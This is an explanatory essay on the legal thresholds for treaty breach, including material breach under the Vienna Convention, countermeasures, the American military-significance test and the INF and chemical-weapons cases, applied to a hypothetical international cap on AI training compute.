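# Legal thresholds for treaty breach: material breach, military significance and violations of an AI compute cap

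## Breach, response and compute caps: the basic terms

A state breaches a treaty when it fails to do what the treaty requires. What the other parties may do in return depends largely on how serious the failure is, and there are several tests of seriousness. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs how states make, read and end treaties, sets a test for material breach. American arms control officials ask whether a violation is militarily significant. Under the law on countermeasures, a response must be commensurate with the injury. States developed these tests in disputes over matters such as missiles and river dams. Some AI researchers now want to add a new kind of obligation, a compute cap, which is an agreed limit on the computation a developer may use to train an AI model. No compute cap is in force between states, so anyone applying the tests to one has to work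 from published drafts.

Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed to such a cap. Each has promised to keep every training run below a fixed size and to declare its large groups of AI chips to inspectors. A year later, A's satellites photograph a new building in B that B has not declared. It has its own electrical substation and rows of cooling units on the roof, and A's analysts think it is a data centre.

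Even if they are right, A does not yet know whether B has broken an obligation. The building may hold ordinary servers that the treaty does not cover. If it holds AI chips, B has broken its promise to declare them but may still have kept its separate promise about training.

A also does not know whether B, as a state, is responsible. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafts statements of international law, set out the usual rule in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct breaches one of its obligations and is attributable to it under international law. If B's army runs the site, attribution is easy. If a private company runs it, the company's acts are not normally B's acts, so to hold B responsible A has to find something that B itself did or failed to do.

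How serious a breach is and how well it is proven are also separate questions. Excellent evidence that B filed a form late permits A to do very little, while poor evidence that B is secretly training a dangerous model is a much harder case, because the photographs show a building, its power supply and its heat, but not what the chips inside are computing. A needs some view on all of these questions before it can decide what it may do.

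### Treaty, breach, object and purpose

Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is an agreement between states that is written and governed by international law, so a leader's remark to the press after a summit is not one. An "agreement" or a "protocol" is a treaty if the states meant it to be legally binding, because the title makes no difference.

A breach is any failure to do what an obligation requires, however minor. Both a declaration submitted a day late and a hidden supercomputer would be breaches. Arms control officials usually call a breach a "violation".

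A material breach is an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose, meaning roughly what the parties made the treaty for. The Vienna Convention uses the phrase "object and purpose" in several places but never defines it. Lawyers infer a treaty's object and purpose from the preamble, the opening articles and the general scheme of the text, which leaves room for argument. For a compute cap, one party might say the purpose is to limit the size of training runs, and another that it is to prevent a dangerous kind of AI, with the size limit only a means. Which reading is accepted affects which provisions count as essential.

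### What the other side may do

The table lists A's possible responses in rising order, from a question to an attack.

| Response | What the state does | Does it need a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Asks the other party to explain something that looks wrong | No; doubt is enough |
| Retorsion | Does something unfriendly but lawful, such as ending aid | No |
| Countermeasure | Does something normally unlawful, short of force, to answer the other state's unlawful act and restore compliance | Yes, though not necessarily a material one |
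| Suspension or termination | Halts treaty obligations for a time (suspension) or ends them (termination) | Yes, a material one, when breach is the ground |
| Withdrawal | Leaves the treaty, usually under a clause that requires notice | No, if the treaty has such a clause |
| Force | Uses its armed forces against the other state | A breach alone is not enough; the UN Charter allows force in self-defence against an armed attack or with Security Council authority |

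The need for a breach is strictest for responses of intermediate severity, not for the most severe ones. If A cannot prove that B has cheated, it can still ask questions, take unfriendly but lawful steps, and withdraw if the treaty has a suitable clause. But it cannot safely stay in the treaty and stop performing its own obligations as a countermeasure, because if B turns out to have done nothing unlawful, A is the one in breach.

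The same act can also fall into different categories in the table. Suppose A stops selling chips to B. If A had no duty to sell them, this is retorsion and needs no justification. If a trade treaty obliges A to sell them, stopping is a countermeasure, and A needs a prior wrong by B to excuse it.

States that withdraw from a treaty often cite a breach. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987 to eliminate a class of missiles, and they meant it to last indefinitely. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian non-compliance.

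### Why the drafts limit training computation

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers until the model performs well, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The unit for measuring it is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one step of arithmetic on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A compute cap is a limit on the number of these operations.

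AI chips are processors designed to do this arithmetic in bulk. Their speed is measured in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with a total in FLOP. The Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second in a standard 16-bit format. It has become a common yardstick, and capacity equal to one such chip is called an H100-equivalent. A thousand H100s running at full speed for 30 days would do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, though real runs waste a good part of that capacity. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

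The treaty also needs a rule for what counts as one operation, because chips can calculate at different levels of precision. Scher and colleagues would count either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number in the 16-bit format, whichever is higher. A lab would therefore count each 8-bit operation as one and each 32-bit operation as more than one. Without such a rule, A and B could agree on every fact about a training run and still disagree about whether it broke the cap.

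Scher and colleagues acknowledge that compute is a proxy. They would rather limit models by capability, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training, and by the time the model exists it may be too late. Compute is known roughly in advance and is fairly easy to define. It also leaves physical traces, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised, expensive chips, and the supply chain that makes them is concentrated enough for governments to watch. Scher and colleagues add that numerical limits prevent disputes over vague wording, and they cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. That seems right about wording, but a numerical limit does not settle how much training happened at a site that no inspector has entered.

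The bigger weakness of a fixed cap is that it gets looser every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run just under the cap two years after signature would produce a model that would have needed nine times as much computation on signing day. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2. Their draft therefore restricts research on algorithms as well as training, which makes the treaty much more intrusive and harder to verify, because satellites can detect far less of research than of training.

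### Talks and promises, late 2026

Any compute cap would have to include the United States and China, which are talking about AI but not publicly negotiating such a limit. In September 2026 they announced a regular AI dialogue, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House expected it to meet by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely, except that the American text says "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese says "AI", because President Trump dislikes the older term. Both governments also promise a channel for reporting incidents. A could use such a channel to ask B about a suspicious building, but the quoted wording does not oblige B to answer and sets no limit on training.

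Trump and Xi Jinping's meeting in Shenzhen in November did not bring a compute cap closer. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Even if both sides put that in writing, it would govern the use of AI in war and would not limit training.

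The AI companies have moved further, at least on paper. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their post omits most of what a lawyer would need to know. As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the post doesn't say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that cheated.

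Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, does not affect loss. A FLOP cap can cover that stage, as the MIRI draft's cap does by defining a training run to include reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.

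Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal from outside the companies, want companies to disclose how they divide their computing capacity and independent auditors to check the disclosures. They would then cap the share that goes to research on making models more capable. In their worked example, that share falls from 64% to 19%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by about a year, which they call most likely insufficient. They would use the year to put something more durable in place, and MIRI's plan is one of their candidates.

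All of these are proposals for companies. If one company broke such a promise, its rivals might have a grievance, but no state would have breached a treaty, so the responses that depend on a breach would not be available. Governments would first have to turn the promise into an obligation of their own.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The fullest published text for a compute cap between states is MIRI's, which exists in two versions. One is a web treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the other is the appendix to a November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues. The web treaty's drafters write that they "are not well-versed in international law", and both versions offer their figures as best guesses. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist. The MIRI draft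 is therefore evidence of what a serious attempt at a cap might contain, but not of what governments would accept.

Both ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require inspectors to monitor large groups of chips, and restrict research. In both, each party also promises to prevent over-limit training by anyone within its jurisdiction, which covers the private company in B's interior. If the company breaks the cap, B has broken its own promise, and A does not have to show that the company was acting for the state. The web treaty also lets a party take Protective Actions, which are measures up to military strikes, to stop prohibited AI development. These go well beyond what a treaty breach ordinarily permits.

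Under both texts, the head of the inspecting body may change the FLOP thresholds immediately if delay would be a security risk, and the change lasts thirty days unless the governing council approves it. Before accusing B, A would have to check which limit applied on the day of the run.

The versions differ most over who decides. The web treaty sets up an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member Executive Council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Each member has one vote and none has a veto. A simple majority can order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and can find that a party has violated the treaty. If B were China or the United States, the others could outvote it.

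In Scher and colleagues' version, the Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China. Its decisions to act, including the approval of challenge inspections, need consensus. Article III contains no exception for a member under suspicion, so B could block the inspection of its own building by voting no. Scher and colleagues accept this because they expect each power to rely on its own intelligence and on its own inspectors, who must approve in writing any sizeable training run on the other's soil. They point to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, which also left each side to judge the other's compliance. A therefore has to judge for itself how serious B's breach is, and no third party reviews that judgment before A responds.

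## Material breach under the Vienna Convention

When a state has to judge another party's breach for itself and their treaty contains no special rule, it starts from Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, in force since 1980. Article 60 governs only whether the other parties may terminate or suspend the treaty in response to a breach. Compensation and countermeasures come under the separate law of state responsibility.

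### What counts as material

Article 60(3), as reproduced in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), defines a material breach as either an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of an essential provision.

Repudiation means trying to escape the whole treaty without a legal ground. *Material Breach and its Exception* (Chatinakrob, 2018) quotes the scholars Bruno Simma and Christian Tams, who take the word to cover every means by which a party intends to free itself from its obligations. B repudiates the cap if it announces that the cap no longer binds it and offers no ground that treaty law accepts, but not if it leaves under a withdrawal clause with proper notice. Open repudiation is easy to recognise but uncommon in arms control, because a state that cheats usually wants the others to keep complying. Most arguments are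 therefore about essential provisions.

A provision can be essential without being central to the treaty's purposes. Gerald Fitzmaurice, who wrote the early drafts for the International Law Commission in the 1950s, used the term "fundamental" breach. His successor, Humphrey Waldock, thought that word set too high a threshold and replaced it with "material" in 1963. The Commission explained in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) that readers might take "fundamental" to cover only provisions that directly touch the treaty's central purposes, although a supporting provision may also have been a large part of a state's reason for joining.

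Inspection clauses are the obvious example. They are not the purpose of an arms control treaty, but a government may refuse to sign without them because it could not otherwise tell whether the others were disarming. According to the United Nations' *692nd meeting* (1963), the record of a Commission debate, the draft under discussion gave refusal to submit to arbitration, where the treaty required it, as an example of material breach. The final text omits this example, but the Commission's commentary kept the wider point that breach of a supporting duty can be material.

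### Responses under bilateral and multilateral treaties

If one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, the other may "invoke the breach as a ground" for terminating the treaty or suspending all or part of it. The Commission chose this phrase deliberately. It agreed that no breach, however serious, ends a treaty automatically, and that a state can't end a treaty simply by alleging a violation. If the accused state denies the breach, or denies that it is material, the two states have a dispute and must try to settle it peacefully.

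While the treaty is suspended, Article 72 bars A and B from doing anything that would obstruct its return to operation. Termination removes that restriction, but the parties keep any rights they acquired by carrying out the treaty, and A can still pursue a claim over the breach.

Responding to a breach is harder when a treaty has many parties, because the response can also harm states that have done nothing wrong. Article 60 gives different powers to different groups of parties.

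| Who responds | Condition | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| All the other parties, unanimously | A material breach | Suspend the treaty in whole or in part, or terminate it, either towards the violator alone or among everyone |
| A party that the breach specially affects | A material breach with a particular effect on that party | Suspend the treaty in whole or in part between itself and the violator |
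| Any party except the violator | A material breach that radically changes every party's position on further performance | Suspend the treaty in whole or in part with respect to itself |

No single state may terminate a multilateral treaty for breach, however badly the breach harms it. The International Law Commission reasoned that the other parties' interests must be considered and that suspension normally gives the injured state enough protection. In 1966 its members voted 12 to 1 to remove an individual right of withdrawal from the draft. A state that wants to leave permanently but cannot get unanimous agreement to termination needs another basis for withdrawing, usually the treaty's own withdrawal clause.

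The Commission's later work on state responsibility gives an example of special effect. If a state pollutes the high seas in breach of a treaty and toxic residue washes up on the beaches of one or two other parties, those coastal states are specially affected, although every party has an interest in compliance. Each of them may suspend the treaty between itself and the polluter.

That does not help much in disarmament. Suppose four states, A, B, C and D, agree to scrap their tanks, and B secretly keeps building them. If A responds by building tanks, it also breaks its promise to C and D, who have complied. Governments raised this problem when they commented on the draft, and the International Law Commission answered it with the rule in the last row of the table. The Commission gave disarmament treaties as the example, since a breach by one party tends to undermine the whole arrangement. It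 accepted that any party must then be able to suspend the treaty towards everyone without first asking permission.

Under this rule, once A suspends the treaty and starts building, C and D have two neighbours that are arming, and B's original breach gives each of them the same right to suspend that A used. One violation can therefore cause a disarmament treaty to collapse, even though every later step is lawful. The Commission accepted this because a complying state might otherwise be unable to protect itself against the threat from the violator.

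Two further paragraphs limit these rules. Paragraph 5, which the conference added, exempts provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect the human person, so if one army mistreats prisoners, its enemy must still treat prisoners decently. Paragraph 4 preserves any provision in the treaty itself that applies to a breach. The parties may define material breach themselves, name a body to decide whether one has occurred, or set a sequence of responses. The wording of these special rules determines whether they replace Article 60 or apply alongside it, and careful drafters say expressly which they intend.

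### Notice, delay and acquiescence

Under Articles 65 and 67, a state that wants to rely on Article 60 must first send the other parties a written notice of the measure it proposes and its reasons. They then have at least three months to object, "except in cases of special urgency". If nobody objects, the state may carry out the measure through a formal instrument, normally signed by its head of state, head of government or foreign minister. The International Law Commission wanted this formality because governments in moments of tension had sometimes denounced treaties in public speeches that they never addressed to the other side.

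An accused state will nearly always object. The parties must then seek a solution by peaceful means such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration. If they find none within twelve months, Article 66 lets either of them ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation. The conciliators have a further year to produce a non-binding report. The whole process can take more than two years.

It is unclear whether A may stop performing in the meantime. The Commission wrote that, after a deadlock, each government would have to judge the situation and act in good faith. The U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971) reproduces a State Department report in which officials complained that the Commission's draft had "left undecided the crucial question" of whether a state could go ahead and terminate when the parties failed to agree. The conference responded by adding the conciliation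 stage, but this only partly resolves the question because conciliation does not bind the parties.

The law professor Duncan Hollis observed in a 2014 Opinio Juris post, *Is Violating “Serious Obligations” of the INF Treaty*, that states largely ignore the procedural requirements.

Under Article 45, a state loses the right to invoke a breach if, knowing the facts, it expressly agrees that the treaty remains in force or acquiesces through its conduct in keeping the treaty going. The State Department expected acquiescence to be the more common case. If A learns of B's hidden building and continues with the treaty as normal for five years, it therefore cannot use the old photographs as grounds for leaving when it wants to leave for another reason. Regular protests should protect A, though Article 45 sets no standard for how often or how firmly it must protest.

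The United States is not a party to the Convention. It signed in April 1970, and President Nixon sent the text to the Senate in November 1971, but the Senate has never approved it. American governments nonetheless treat much of the Convention as customary international law, the unwritten law that arises when states consistently act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. In its 1971 report, the State Department called the Convention the "authoritative guide to current treaty law and practice" and described the right to respond to a material breach as a long-standing doctrine. China joined in 1997 with a reservation to Article 66. In a dispute between the two countries over a compute cap, Article 60 would apply as custom, and neither could use Article 66 to force the other into conciliation.

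### Essential provision or grave violation?

Read literally, Article 60 makes material breach depend on the importance of the provision violated, not on the gravity of the violation. Suppose the duty to declare chip clusters is essential to a compute cap, and B mistakenly leaves one small cluster off its list. On this reading, the omission is a material breach, and A may terminate the whole treaty over it.

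The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers that publishes influential summaries of the law, would not accept that result. Its *Restatement (Third) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (1987) requires a *significant* violation of an essential provision. Chatinakrob also concludes that the violation must be substantial.

When it drafted the convention's articles, the International Law Commission was unanimous that only a breach "of a serious character" should allow termination or suspension. Its members wrote that in many past cases, the state denouncing a treaty had decided to end it for other reasons and alleged a violation mainly as a pretext. They also cited an arbitration between Peru and Chile, which had agreed in the 1880s to let a vote decide the future of the provinces of Tacna and Arica. Peru later argued that Chile's conduct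 had made a fair vote impossible and so released Peru from the agreement. President Calvin Coolidge, the arbitrator, rejected the argument in 1925. He found that only abuses serious enough to frustrate the agreement's purpose could end it, and that Peru had not shown any.

The convention's text supports critics of the Restatement reading, such as Mohammed Gomaa in a 1996 book on suspending and terminating treaties for breach. They can also cite the negotiations at Vienna, where, according to the United Nations' *Documents of the Conference*, Finland proposed adding "or a violation which in itself is of a serious character" to the definition. Delegates rejected this in May 1968 by 33 votes to 14, with 41 abstentions. The United States proposed that the response should depend on "the nature and extent of the breach", and then withdrew the proposal.

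The Finnish vote is weaker evidence than it seems. Finland's proposal used "or", so that a grave violation of *any* provision would count as material. This would have given states more ways out of their treaties, and a delegate could oppose it while still believing that a trivial violation of an essential provision should not count. The American proposal is closer to the disputed point. But the United States withdrew it on the understanding that delegates would consider it with a different article, on separating some treaty clauses from the rest, so there is no vote to show what the conference thought of it.

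The most likely explanation for the text is that the Commission wanted to exclude minor breaches and believed that the word "essential" would do so. But the word works poorly when a minor breach concerns an essential provision. Ceylon's delegate anticipated this kind of problem in 1967, commenting that it would often be difficult to tell whether a breach was material, according to a compilation by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO).

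Simma and Tams would address the problem by requiring a state that relies on Article 60 to respond proportionately, so A might suspend a clause or two over the missing cluster but could not terminate the treaty. Gomaa disagrees and thinks the article's conditions and choice of remedies already ensure enough proportionality.

A more recent arbitration suggests how judges may handle it. Croatia and Slovenia had agreed to arbitrate their border dispute. In 2015, intercepted calls revealed that the arbitrator Slovenia had chosen was discussing the tribunal's confidential deliberations with a Slovenian official. Croatia declared a material breach and announced that it was terminating the agreement. In 2016 the tribunal, with new members, ruled that Slovenia had broken the agreement. But it also found that it could repair the damage and finish the case, so the breach had not defeated the agreement's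 object and purpose, and Croatia had no right to terminate. The tribunal's independence must be about as essential as any provision in an arbitration agreement. Even so, the agreement survived because the violation had a limited effect. The literal reading probably fits the words of Article 60 better, but a court would probably decide a trivial case closer to the Restatement's approach.

### Three rulings of the World Court

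The International Court of Justice has accepted a claim of material breach in one leading case and rejected such claims in two others.

In the case where it agreed, South Africa had governed Namibia, then called South West Africa, since 1920 under a League of Nations mandate. The mandate obliged South Africa to promote the welfare of the inhabitants and to report on its administration. South Africa introduced apartheid there and, after the League dissolved, refused to accept UN supervision. The UN General Assembly declared the mandate at an end in 1966. South Africa objected that the mandate contained no power of revocation and could not be revoked without its consent.

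In its advisory opinion of 21 June 1971, the Court upheld the General Assembly's decision as a proper response to a "deliberate and persistent violation of obligations which destroys the very object and purpose" of the relationship. It held that the right to terminate for breach exists even where a treaty does not mention it, except for provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, and that the right does not depend on the wrongdoer's consent. The Court also found that the Vienna Convention's rules on breach codified existing custom "in many respects", which is largely why states outside the Convention take Article 60 seriously.

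South Africa's conduct was so far above any plausible threshold that the opinion helps little in locating it. Fitzmaurice, by then a judge, dissented on a point that bears on arms control. According to Chatinakrob, he argued that denying that an obligation exists is not the same as repudiating it. Accused governments typically deny the obligation by insisting that the treaty does not cover what they did, and seldom announce that they are finished with the treaty.

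Hungary lost the second case largely because it terminated the treaty too early. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build a joint system of dams, locks and power stations on the Danube at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing environmental dangers. Czechoslovakia responded with a substitute plan, Variant C, to divert most of the river into a canal on its own side of the border. On 19 May 1992, while Variant C was still under construction, Hungary gave notice that it would terminate the treaty on 25 May. Czechoslovakia did not begin diverting the water until October.

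On 25 September 1997 the Court held that the 1977 treaty remained in force, although both states had broken it. Building the works for Variant C had not been unlawful, and Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the river. Hungary's notice in May was therefore premature, because there was not yet a breach to invoke. The six days between notice and termination also counted against Hungary. Both sides accepted that Articles 65 to 67 broadly reflected custom, and the Court held that they contain procedural principles based on a duty of good faith. Hungary had also weakened its own position by abandoning its share of the work first. The Court added that only a material breach of the treaty itself can justify terminating it, while violations of other rules may at most justify measures such as countermeasures.

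The ruling on timing is awkward for a state that monitors a rival by satellite. By the same reasoning, if a compute cap prohibited only oversized training runs, B would not breach it by building a data centre that could carry one out, however obvious the intention. A would have to wait for the run before claiming a breach, unless the treaty also banned the construction or required B to declare it.

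The Interim Accord case of 2011 arose from a dispute between Greece and its northern neighbour, now North Macedonia, over the neighbour's name. In a 1995 accord, signed while the dispute was unresolved, Greece promised not to object if the country applied to join international organisations under a provisional name. But Greece objected to its NATO membership at the Bucharest summit in April 2008. When the neighbour sued, Greece denied breaching the accord and argued in the alternative that the neighbour's own material breaches excused any breach by Greece.

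On 5 December 2011 the Court found that Greece had established only one breach by its neighbour, an army unit's use of a symbol that the accord prohibited. That use had ended in 2004. The Court held that it was not a material breach, and that Greece had not shown that its 2008 objection was a response to it. The Court gave almost no reasons for the first finding. It may have thought the incident too slight, which would fit the Restatement, or the clause about symbols inessential, which would fit the literal text of the Vienna Convention. The second finding is clearer. A state that wants to justify its conduct by a breach has to show that it acted because of the breach, and is unlikely to persuade judges if it first raises an old breach in court.

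### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty prohibited the United States and Russia from possessing, producing or flight-testing ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the United States declared publicly that Russia was violating the treaty with a cruise missile that American officials later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied the charge and made counter-accusations, including one about American missile-defence launchers in Europe.

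The United States did not call this a material breach, though it could have. The treaty's main purpose was to ban having and testing such missiles, so if the facts were right, Russia had violated an essential provision on any reading of Article 60. Hollis noted the absence of the word "material" in an Opinio Juris post written within hours of the news. The remedies for material breach are suspension and termination, and the United States wanted neither because it wanted to keep Russia bound. He suggested that "violation" pointed instead to the law of state responsibility, under which the United States could demand that Russia stop and could take countermeasures if it did not. This explanation is persuasive, but "violation" is also the usual word in American compliance reports, so the choice may mean less than lawyers infer from it.

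By early 2017 American officials were reporting that Russia had moved from testing the missile to deploying it. That December, Congress declared in a defence act that Russia's actions were a material breach and that the United States could lawfully suspend the treaty in response. President Trump announced in October 2018 that he intended to leave the treaty, and complained that China, which had never been a party, was free to build the same class of missile. On 4 December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it sixty days to return to compliance.

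Russia did not comply. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's container and said the missile had a range of 480 kilometres, just under the limit. In early February the United States suspended its obligations and gave formal notice of withdrawal, and Russia announced that it was also suspending the treaty. The treaty's withdrawal clause required six months' notice, which ran out on 2 August 2019.

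The United States seems to have adopted the label "material breach" because it now wanted to suspend the INF Treaty, which had a clause for withdrawal but none for suspension. Deployment made Russia's breach graver, but it cannot be the main reason, because the label was already available in 2014. Article 60, or the customary law behind it, allowed work on banned American missiles to start in February, when the United States would otherwise have had to observe the ban in full during the six months' notice. The order of events also resembles the pattern that worried the International Law Commission, in which a state decides to leave and makes the legal finding afterwards. That does not show the finding was false. NATO's members endorsed it, and Russia's missile was a problem before Trump took office.

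American officials gave mixed assessments of the missile's military importance. General Philip Breedlove, NATO's commander in Europe, said in 2014 that the alliance would have to deal with such a weapon if Russia brought it into Europe. In March 2017 General Paul Selva, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a House committee that the deployed missile put most NATO facilities in Europe at risk. But he also told Congress that year that Russia gained no advantage in Europe from the missile, given where it was deployed, and that the treaty did not prevent American forces from meeting any military requirement. These statements are compatible if the missile added a threat to targets that Russia could already hit with weapons launched from ships and aircraft. The legal finding was unaffected, because Article 60 does not require military harm.

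The United States followed a looser procedure than the Convention's, giving Russia sixty days when Article 65 requires at least three months except in cases of special urgency. It could hardly claim special urgency after complaining about the missile for more than four years. But as a non-party to the Convention, it was bound only by customary law, and it did give reasons, a deadline and a chance to comply, far more than Hungary, which gave six days' notice. Russia could have argued under Article 45 that the United States had lost the right to invoke the breach, because it had spent those years insisting that it wanted the treaty to continue. That argument would probably have failed, because the United States had protested throughout and, by its account, the violation was continuing and growing.

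### The missed chemical weapons deadline

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 required its parties to destroy their chemical weapons by 29 April 2012 at the latest. The United States and Russia, which had declared by far the largest stocks, missed that deadline. By then the United States had destroyed about 90% of its declared stock and Russia a little over 60%. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, more than eleven years late.

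Koplow's *Train Wreck* (2013), published while destruction was still under way, concluded that both countries were in material breach. It rejected the available excuses, such as impossibility and a fundamental change of circumstances, and held that neither the absence of bad faith nor the remaining weapons' limited military significance made a difference. That follows easily from the text of Article 60, since destroying the stocks is one of the treaty's purposes. It probably follows from the Restatement as well, because holding thousands of tonnes of poison gas years past the deadline is a significant violation of a disarmament duty, even if the gas had little military use.

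No party terminated or suspended the treaty. In December 2011, five months before the deadline, the parties had decided by 101 votes to 1, with Iran opposed, that the late states should finish destroying their stockpiles as soon as possible under closer reporting and inspection. Article 60's remedies were of little use to the parties. Unanimous termination would have ended the ban on chemical weapons because two states were slow to comply with it. An individual party could have argued that the breach radically changed every party's position, but suspending the treaty would have freed that party to make chemical weapons itself, which no government that valued the treaty wanted.

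Unlike a secret violator, the two late states had also declared their stocks, admitted the delay, and continued destroying weapons under international inspection. Koplow credits American diplomats with managing the breach well through openness, but considers the quiet outcome a mistake. He thinks a muted response to such a plain violation by the leading military powers damages respect for arms control law generally, and that the United States should have admitted the breach publicly and accepted some penalty. He may be right about the example it set, but the other parties got the weapons destroyed, and a suspension seems unlikely to have sped that up.

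By choosing to carry on, the parties also made it harder to suspend the treaty later over the missed deadline. A party that had voted for the 2011 decision would have faced an objection under Article 45, because it had agreed, with full knowledge of the facts, that the treaty should stay in operation.

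## The American test of military significance

Koplow could find the United States and Russia in material breach over poison gas of little military use because Article 60 contains no test of harm. American officials use a separate test that is almost entirely about harm. It grew out of Senate hearings on nuclear treaties with the Soviet Union, where senators wanted to know whether the Soviets could cheat and get away with it. Witnesses could not honestly promise that American intelligence would detect every violation, so they promised that it would detect any violation large enough to threaten American security, early enough for the United States to respond.

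A violation of that size is militarily significant. Verification is effective if the United States can detect such a violation in time to deny the violator the benefit. Officials argued for about twenty years over how much more to demand.

### From adequate to effective verification

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s limited long-range nuclear weapons but produced no inspections on either side's soil, so each country relied on its own satellites, radars and listening posts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, American officials called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset the danger. The Congressional Research Service (1982) describes the practice of grading adequacy by levels of confidence, from "high" to "very low", citing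 July 1979 testimony by Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearings on the SALT II treaty.

Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman set out the reasoning that summer in a paper for a mock Senate hearing in Ohio, published in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979). They saw little value in winning "technical, legal points" against the Soviets, because no judge had compulsory jurisdiction over the superpowers. They considered verification adequate if the chance of timely discovery was high enough to deter a significant violation.

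The Reagan administration thought this standard too lenient. Its officials believed that the Soviet Union would break treaty provisions even when it gained nothing militarily, and that the United States suffered politically if the Soviets seemed to violate treaties at will. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1983 to 1987, took the strictest position, wanting the United States to be able to detect any violation, whatever its significance. The administration dropped the word "adequate" and demanded "effective" verification.

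The question of how much verification is enough was mainly American. In *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Allan Krass pointed out that the Soviet Union had never had to settle on a minimum, at least in public, and argued instead about the maximum inspection it would tolerate. Krass also thought the American quarrel was really about military doctrine. People who believed that a few extra warheads made no difference between two enormous arsenals could accept "adequate" verification, while those who saw value in even a marginal lead could not.

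The Reagan administration adopted a looser standard once it had a treaty of its own to defend. Paul Nitze, its senior arms control adviser, addressed the National Press Club on 15 December 1987, a week after the signing of the INF Treaty. He said that the United States had to know, in time to respond, whether the other side had exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way". The text is in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). At the Senate's INF hearings he added that the purpose of responding was to "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". The Foreign Relations Committee printed this definition in its 1992 report on the START treaty, and David Hafemeister, a physicist then on the committee's staff, quotes it from that report in *Presidential Report to the Congress*.

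Nitze's "effective" was therefore close to Brown's "adequate", and the Congressional Research Service found the two standards quite similar in practice. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, quote Nitze's assurance to the senators of "high confidence, not perfect confidence". He had explained in the Press Club speech that only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered any hope of a guarantee, and that the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right on American soil.

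In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition at the hearings on START, the treaty that cut both sides' long-range arsenals, but added that verification should also reveal "patterns of marginal violations that do not present immediate risk to U.S. security". This was partly a return to Adelman's position, though Baker was concerned with patterns rather than every isolated lapse. Milburn and Watman had made a similar point in 1979, calling for monitoring good enough to spot trends that signalled an intention to abandon the treaty.

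### The timing inequality

Nitze's definition is at bottom a claim about time. Verification is effective if:

**detection time + response time < time the violator needs to gain a usable advantage**

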